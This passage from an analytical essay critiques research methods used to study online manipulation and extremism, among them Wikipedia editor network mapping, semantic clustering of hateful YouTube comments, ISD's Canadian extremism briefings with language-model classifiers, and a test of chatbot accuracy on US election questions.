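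### Network mapping and the Wikipedia study

Following links from public channels to private groups is a simple form of network mapping. The analyst chooses a starting set of accounts or pages, known as seeds, and decides what counts as a link, such as a shared post, a mention or an edit to the same page. Software then draws each account or page as a dot, called a node, and each link as a line. It also searches for clusters, which are groups of nodes with more links to each other than to the rest of the map. The software cannot determine why a cluster exists, so analysts have to read the material to find out.

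Miller, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Information Warfare and Wikipedia*, used this method to look for signs of organised manipulation. They started with the English-language article on the Russo-Ukrainian War. By 1 March 2022, 1,766 users had edited it, and Wikipedia had blocked 89 of them. Three of those were faulty bots, leaving 86 editors. Wikipedia had blocked 41 of these over suspected "sock puppets" (several accounts that one person uses to deceive) and others for offences such as abuse, vandalism or persistent unsourced claims. These blocks do not show that the editors were Russian agents.

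The 86 editors had edited 332,990 pages. The team linked each editor to every page they had changed, and kept only pages that at least two of the 86 had edited. The map had 22,335 pages and 53,552 links. One cluster concerned airports and aviation, where three editors overlapped heavily. Another concerned Iraq, Libya and Islamic State and included known sock puppets. Miller and colleagues suggested that some people might be splitting their edits between accounts to avoid notice, as a Wikipedia administrator had suspected in one investigation.

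They also warned that editing the same pages does not imply coordination, since people often edit subjects they know. Some overlap would occur even by chance. If two editors have changed n₁ and n₂ pages at random out of N, they should have about

n₁ × n₂ / N

pages in common. In an encyclopedia of six million articles, two people who had each edited 10,000 would share about 17. Real editors crowd into popular subjects and share many more. The 86 averaged over 9,000 edits each, so a good deal of overlap was likely without any plot. Nor do links show agreement. Two opponents who keep undoing each other's changes look just as closely connected as two allies.

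The choice of seeds also shaped the map. All 86 had edited the war article, so that page already connected them all to one another. Starting with blocked editors of an article on vaccines would have produced different clusters. Gizmodo nevertheless reported that the study had exposed "a network of shadowy editors".

The team next examined what the blocked editors had added to the war article. Of their 681 edits, 22 contained links to sites that analysts considered state-sponsored or state-affiliated. The analysts read these 22 and judged that 16, or 2.3 per cent of the 681, fitted Kremlin narratives, for example by adding official Russian statements or making pro-Western accounts sound less objective. The analysts' label for the sites was also loose, as their list included Ukraine's state news agency and The Blaze, a private conservative outlet in the United States.

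A second map linked editors to the web addresses they had added, this time including editors whom Wikipedia had not blocked. The team used it to find an anonymous user whose edit was almost identical to a known sock puppet's. This is stronger evidence of a connection than a shared interest in airports, because few people would independently write the same passage with the same source. However, Wikipedia numbers its revisions in order, and the anonymous edit has the lower number, so it appears to have come first. The sock puppet's owner may have written both, or may have restored a stranger's deleted text.

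Finally, the team searched all the pages the 86 had edited and found state-affiliated links on 667 of them. They thought this might identify other threatened pages with high precision, but their own results give reason to doubt it. The page with the most such edits, 243, was a list of traffic collisions, and others concerned Formula One and the actress Fan Bingbing. State-affiliated links can be ordinary citations, as when an article cites a Russian news agency for a bus crash in Russia.

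Miller and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared blocked editors with unblocked ones. This is a serious gap, because without the comparison nobody can tell whether blocked editors cited state media unusually often. They also said that they had described accounts already known to be suspicious and had not tested whether the method could detect new ones. In *Disinformatsiya*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer (2022) praised the report's description of Wikipedia's defences but found that the team had missed much existing research on detecting sock puppets. Only one of the report's 39 references was a peer-reviewed paper. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had a working prototype of a detection tool by December 2020.

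Looking beyond the main article still made sense. According to the University of Michigan's School of Information, a separate study concluded that Wikipedia was good at keeping false information out of its articles on the war, but biased or false material in peripheral articles often took longer to find and remove.

### Semantic mapping and "Narratives of Hate"

Semantic mapping groups texts by meaning. Software of this kind usually converts each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. A common measure of the similarity between two vectors, a and b, is

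similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software then gathers similar texts into clusters, and analysts read the clusters and name them. Unlike a classifier, it needs no categories in advance, so it can reveal themes that nobody thought to look for.

In *Narratives of Hate*, Rose and Matlach (2024) used it to find out what hateful YouTube comments said during the first months of the Israel-Hamas war. For antisemitism, they collected videos published from 1 October 2023 by 593 accounts whose earlier videos had attracted antisemitic comments.

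| Step | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Seed accounts | 593 |
| Videos from those accounts | 732,616 |
| Videos matching the keywords | 156,723 |
| Comments on those videos | 48,918,039 |
| English comments matching the keywords | 610,513 |
| Comments flagged as antisemitic | 194,695 |

A classifier from an earlier ISD-CASM project flagged the comments. The team then mapped 100,000 posts, of which a third were flagged comments, a third were comments the classifier had judged not hateful, and a third came from 4chan, for quality control. The map therefore included only about 33,000 of the 194,695 flagged comments. Rose and Matlach do not say whether their percentages describe this sample or whether they later sorted the rest into the same themes.

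Analysts labelled the clusters and grouped the hateful ones into themes. Labelling whole clusters saves a lot of reading but introduces some errors. For instance, the analysts counted clusters claiming that Israel had staged the 7 October attack if most of the posts in them were antisemitic, so the count could include a minority of posts that were not. Each post could also belong to only one cluster. One comment that accused "Zionists" of killing Jesus appears under antisemitism related to the conflict, although the accusation is medieval and the report has a separate theme for medieval accusations.

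Rose and Matlach report a precision of 83 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent, averaged over all themes for both antisemitism and anti-Muslim hate. This average can hide weak themes, such as comments about Israel. Rose and Matlach first write that the existing classifier rechecked anti-Israel comments and that analysts labelled "conflict-related antisemitism" by hand, but later write that experts labelled a sample to train an extra classifier, which reached 71 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall. Where they mention hand-labelling, they may have meant the anti-Muslim comments about the conflict, which analysts did label by hand.

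These were the antisemitic themes, as shares of the antisemitic posts that fitted any theme:

- Conspiracy theories, such as a "Zionist" plot behind world politics: 32 per cent
- Claims that Jews control a particular government, industry or institution: 29 per cent
- Classic antisemitism, mostly religious and medieval: 28 per cent
- Antisemitism related to the conflict: 7 per cent
- Language from the far right, such as praise of Hitler: 3 per cent

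Among anti-Muslim comments, 55 per cent portrayed Muslims or Islam as inherently violent and 19 per cent described them as invaders or as unable to integrate.

Rose and Matlach concluded that the war had amplified old hatreds more than it had created new ones, and that public debate focuses too much on the disputed border between antisemitism and criticism of Israel. The first conclusion is plausible, since most of the themes are much older than the war. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the 7 per cent depends on how they drew the categories. They assigned a comment to the conflict theme only if it had no other reasonable interpretation. They also classed as conspiracies the theory that Israel staged the attack and claims that Jews had bought American support for the war, although both are about the conflict.

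The overall rate of 0.4 per cent (194,695 of 48.9 million comments) does not show how common hate is on YouTube. The team chose accounts that had attracted hateful comments before, which raises the figure. The keyword filter then removed nearly 99 per cent of the comments before classification, which lowers it by an unknown amount. A fair estimate would need a random sample of YouTube comments.

Rose and Matlach acknowledged this by calling the data a "snapshot" of the relative proportions of different narratives and leaving the numbers off the vertical axes of their charts. But the choice of accounts affects the proportions too. Rose and Matlach suggested that far-right language was rare because they had collected comments from mainstream channels, and that claims of Jewish control of YouTube might be common because the comments came from YouTube. They were also surprised to find no theme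 about Islam oppressing women, a familiar anti-Muslim trope, and thought the software might have failed to group those comments.

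## Restricted data, platform tests and outside criticism, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 the large platforms made it harder for researchers to obtain posts. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free use of its API, and it also ended the generous access it had given academics. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers now have to apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, which limits what they can download and share with others for checking.

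Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, use public data. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to ask national regulators to approve requests for unpublished data. Both routes are only for research on systemic risks within the EU, so they are little help in studying Canadian extremists or American elections, and they do not cover small platforms such as Gab. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

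The law has not yet restored the data access that researchers lost. In July 2026, Mamaev, Angus and colleagues wrote in *Building National Research Infrastructure for Digital Platform Observability at Scale* that its practical implications were still unclear. They list X, Facebook and Instagram among the services that have restricted or withdrawn API access, and Reddit, Mastodon and Bluesky among those that still allow collection. Access to the large platforms has become conditional but has not ended. ISD still collected nearly half a million posts from X in the spring of 2026.

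According to ISD's *Privacy Notice*, updated in June 2026, its researchers use official APIs and scraping, in which software copies material from web pages. The Digital Analysis Unit also draws on the Bright Initiative. Through this programme, the data company Bright Data gives selected non-profits free public web data and expertise (Bright Data, *The Bright Initiative*, 2025). ISD does not say which of its studies have used that data.

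Each route misses some data. The platform decides which posts researchers can get through an API and how far back those posts go. Scrapers miss material that a page loads only when someone clicks or scrolls, and they tend to break when a site changes. Bright Data's material is public, so it excludes private groups, and readers cannot see how the company chose what to collect. None of the three reliably recovers posts that users or moderators deleted before collection.

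### NOTORIOUS

Twitter's decision came 16 months into NOTORIOUS, a German project on how disinformation spreads between platforms. The federal research ministry funded the project from October 2021 to March 2025, according to the catalogue entry for Börgmann's *Verbundprojekt NOTORIOUS* (2025). ISD Germany monitored events and online debate, the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg built the software, and the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences identified relevant accounts and narratives. Jan Nicola Beyer, who supports the Digital Analysis Unit from ISD Germany, helped develop the methods.

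Stöcker's final report, *Schlussbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis Verbundprojekt NOTORIOUS*, describes the methods. For the largest case study, the partners used keywords to collect 3.3 million German-language posts about climate and the environment, published from 2019 to 2023 on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and Telegram. The software linked any two posts whose similarity in meaning exceeded a set threshold. The Infomap algorithm then searched for densely linked groups, and the most central posts in each group served as typical examples.

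The partners still had to find the clusters likely to contain false claims. They looked for posts close in meaning to claims that fact-checkers had already examined, for accounts on ISD's list of far-right actors, and for a high proportion of Telegram posts. They also picked some clusters at random. Analysts then coded by hand the 1,484 posts in the resulting 38 clusters.

In its summary, the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Destructive Discourse* calls the first two signs effective indicators of false or misleading content. Analysts can test this claim against the random clusters by comparing how much false content each kind of cluster contained. The finding that Telegram is an important platform for such content is weaker, because the partners chose some clusters because they contained many Telegram posts.

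The Hamburg team later applied the method to climate posts on Twitter from around the time of Musk's takeover. The share of suspicious posts rose, but Stöcker reports no clear sign that the takeover increased climate falsehoods. The rise in antisemitic tweets that ISD found therefore does not show that the quality of posts on Twitter declined in general.

### The Canadian briefing of September 2026

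ISD has published regular counts of posts by Canadian extremists since 2024. Its *Online Domestic Extremism in Canada Data Briefing* (2026), which covers March to May 2026, credits CASM Technology with helping to find accounts and build the violent speech classifier, but does not mention the Digital Analysis Unit.

ISD began with lists from its earlier projects and from other people's research. CASM's software then searched for accounts that known extremists engaged with or that platforms recommended alongside them, and analysts checked each candidate. An account had to be clearly based in Canada, with some exceptions for transnational movements. It also had to describe itself as extremist, be identified as extremist in existing research, or have posted at least five items that clearly promoted ideas such as racism, xenophobia or nationalism. ISD and CASM repeat the search every quarter.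 The method is good at finding accounts near those already on the list, but not extremists with no connection to them.

By May 2026 the list had 822 accounts on eight platforms. ISD collected posts from 479 of them, on X, Telegram, Facebook, YouTube and Instagram. The 65 accounts on TikTok, Gab and Rumble contributed nothing to the counts. Only 36 of the 152 Facebook accounts counted as active, compared with 279 of the 357 on X. Facebook may have more abandoned accounts, or ISD may have been unable to collect posts from some of the Facebook accounts.

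Language models now do much of the classification. Software first discards any post without a keyword for one of eight target groups, such as migrants, Muslims or Jewish people. GPT-4o or its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, then classifies the remaining posts as hateful or not, using a separate prompt for each group. A similar process for violent speech starts with a list of 362 words and phrases. ISD tested the prompts on posts that analysts had labelled, and marked borderline cases so that it could score the models with and without them, but it did not publish the scores.

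The scores matter because hateful posts are rare even in this data. If 1 per cent of the harmless posts got through both stages by mistake, they would account for about 6,100 of the 16,669 posts that ISD counted as hateful.

ISD's preceding *Online Domestic Extremism in Canada Data Briefing* (2026) makes it possible to check how far the changes came from adding accounts.

| | December to February | March to May | Change |
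|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts on the list | 774 | 822 | +6% |
| Active accounts | 437 | 479 | +10% |
| Posts | 578,284 | 625,599 | +8% |
| Posts per active account per day | 14.7 | 14.2 | −3% |
| Posts classed as hateful | 18,209 | 16,669 | −8% |
| Posts classed as violent | 2,655 | 2,198 | −17% |

The growth in posts is a matter of coverage. ISD followed more accounts, and the average account posted slightly less.

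The fall in hate is harder to dismiss, because adding accounts cannot by itself reduce the number of hateful posts. The share of posts that were hateful fell from 3.1 to 2.7 per cent (ISD prints 2.6). It fell on both main platforms, from roughly 3.5 to 2.8 per cent on X and from 2.5 to 2.2 per cent on Telegram, so a shift in posting from one to the other does not explain it. Even if the 42 extra accounts had posted at the average rate and posted nothing hateful, the share among the other accounts would have been about 2.9 per cent, still below 3.1.

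That still does not prove that the same people became less hateful. Some accounts may have dropped out while others joined, which the net figure of 42 would not show. Telegram posts also fell by 18 per cent although ISD followed nine more channels, which could mean that prolific channels posted less or that ISD failed to collect some of their messages. Separate figures for accounts active in both quarters would resolve most of this uncertainty.

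Comparisons over a longer period are even less reliable. ISD's earlier *Data Briefing* (2025) drew on 545 accounts, and at some point ISD added LGBTQ people to the groups whose abuse it counts, which would raise the total even if behaviour had not changed. ISD describes this addition as new in its spring 2026 annex, but it had already counted 3,196 posts abusing LGBTQ people in the preceding briefing. The annex also puts the dataset at 1,064,966 posts, which is the total for June to November 2025. ISD seems to have carried the text over without updating it.

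A more damaging error affects one of the main findings. The briefing's text reports 2,946 posts against Asian Canadians, the second-highest figure, and says that such hate has never been so visible. Its table instead lists 2,946 anti-LGBTQ posts and 2,609 anti-Asian posts, which puts anti-Asian posts fourth. The text and table also give different figures for antisemitic posts. Anti-Asian hate rose according to both, but its rank depends on which set of labels is right.

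To list popular topics, ISD applied semantic mapping to all posts from the smaller sources but only half of those from X. It also included a 5 per cent sample of 4chan posts by anonymous users with a Canadian flag, whom nobody had vetted as extremists. The software left 53.8 per cent of the messages outside any cluster. ISD describes this as typical for social media, and it probably is, but so many messages were left out that the topic counts are best read as a rough ranking of the themes that were easiest to group.

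### Testing chatbots with set questions

The Canadian study observes what people chose to post, so it cannot show how a platform would have treated a different post or what the platform's users saw. In a test with set inputs, researchers decide what to ask or which account to use, keep everything else the same, and record what the system does. Such a test can establish that a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a particular question, or that changing the language makes its answers worse, but not how many people ask that question or act on the answer.

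For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six AI models in June 2026, ahead of the American midterm elections. ISD's American branch produced the study with support from the McCain Institute, and the study credits neither the Digital Analysis Unit nor CASM. For each of ten states, the team wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five that assumed or hinted at something false or misleading about election fraud. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers.

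They compiled correct answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. A language model compared each response with these answers and flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then assigned the codes. An answer counted as incomplete if its main point was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, be turned away or have a ballot rejected.

In English, 71 per cent of the answers were accurate and complete, 16 per cent were incomplete, 6 per cent were outdated and 6 per cent were otherwise wrong. In Spanish, only 55 per cent were accurate and complete, and 18 per cent were outdated or wrong.

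| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

If the 150 questions per language are treated as a random sample, each English score has a margin of error of roughly five to eight points. The gap between the top two models and the other four is therefore reliable, but the order of the bottom four means little. The overall drop in Spanish is also too large to be chance.

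Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November instead of 3 November. Other mistakes came from changes in the law. Arizona voters whose ballot signatures do not match have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. Such a widespread error suggests that the current rule was hard to find online. Only about a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, probably because the model had not searched the web.

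The results do not show how often an average voter would encounter errors. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent legal changes and disputes, where errors were more likely. They queried five of the models through an API, which may lack safeguards present in the consumer apps, and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand. They also asked each question only once, although a model can give different answers to the same question.

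The models did well on the misleading questions, rejecting the false claim in 91 per cent of English answers and 89 per cent of Spanish ones, and endorsing it in only 11 of 600 answers. A language model classified these answers. Analysts checked 5 per cent of its decisions, or about 30 answers, and put its accuracy at between 92 and 100 per cent. Even if all 30 were classified correctly, the overall error rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. The exact number of endorsements is therefore unreliable, but there is little doubt that the models rejected the false claim at a high rate.

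The coding rules were also debatable. When asked how many noncitizens vote undetected in Ohio, GPT-5.5 gave an estimate of "roughly 0–20" in a major election, not hundreds or thousands. Under the instructions, this answer was counted as endorsing the false claim and adding a new one, because nobody can measure undetected votes. The estimate was unsupported, but many readers would take the answer as a rebuttal. The instructions given to the coding model also included the expected results, such as "real mass" in two of the categories for rejection, which could have influenced its decisions.

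### Categories, funding and checking

The choice of categories is the most serious weakness in this research. Global News, covering an earlier Canadian briefing, noted that ISD defines domestic extremists broadly, including people who pursue their aims without violence. ISD defends this by arguing that non-violent extremism can also threaten democracy and minority rights. It says it excludes radical criticism of the status quo unless that criticism promotes a supremacist or authoritarian society.

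The coding rules do not fully maintain that distinction, because they list nationalism among the features that can qualify an account, and many nationalists are not supremacists. ISD's definition of domestic extremism also refers to racial, ethnic or cultural supremacy and names "strong state advocacy" as a common feature. Yet a fifth of the posts came from anti-government extremists, whom ISD describes as rejecting the authority of the state. There may be good reasons to study this group, but none follows from the definition.

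ISD's *Information Warfare and Online Manipulation* defines disinformation as false, misleading or manipulated content intended to deceive or harm, while misinformation requires no such intent. Stöcker acknowledges that intent is hard to establish and explains that NOTORIOUS usually assumed it when prominent accounts repeatedly and systematically made false or misleading claims.

For the climate study, the partners avoided the problem by counting both kinds together. They also included personal attacks and attempts to deflect attention, because these mattered to the debate. Personal attacks made up 40.7 per cent of the narratives, and arguments for delaying climate action another 21.9 per cent. An insult or a complaint that a policy costs too much may be unfair without being false. The partners had good reason to study such posts, but readers who see them labelled misinformation and disinformation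 will overestimate how many falsehoods the study found.

ISD's funding gives outsiders another reason to be cautious and to want data they can check. Public Safety Canada's Community Resilience Fund supported the Canadian briefing, whose second most common topic was attacks on the prime minister, Mark Carney. ISD published a disclaimer that the views do not necessarily represent those of the Canadian government, but it does not cover whether officials helped choose the categories. ISD also lists Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a supporter of its grant programmes for community groups, and its American branch later ranked a Google model second of six. Nothing in the chatbot study suggests favouritism, and it reports that Gemini hedged on 18 per cent of the misleading questions.

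The two 2026 studies differ sharply on that test. De la Fuente and colleagues published their questions and full coding instructions, and they offer the answers and codes to researchers on request. Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly once the companies update their models, but others can recode the saved answers. The Canadian briefing does not include the full list of accounts, the prompts or any accuracy scores. It therefore falls short of ISD's promise, made in its privacy notice, that each report will present its AI methods "clearly and fully".

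ISD has a legitimate reason to withhold some of this, since the data includes named people's political and religious views. For each project it keeps a notice explaining what it collects and why, which it supplies on request but does not publish. But privacy does not explain the missing accuracy scores, which identify no one. Governments and official inquiries also use such work. For example, the exhibit list of Australia's Royal Commission (2026) includes the Canadian briefing for December to February.

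Objections to ISD's policy aims are a separate matter. ISD has supplied evidence to Ofcom, the British regulator, for enforcing the Online Safety Act, and in its chatbot study it calls on lawmakers to require risk assessments from AI developers. The Canadian briefing covers conspiracy theories and hate speech that fall short of a crime. Someone who believes that governments should not pay to monitor lawful speech could object to this work even if every classification were correct. A supporter of stricter regulation also has good reason to want the missing scores, because a regulator that relies on a faulty count may act against the wrong platform.
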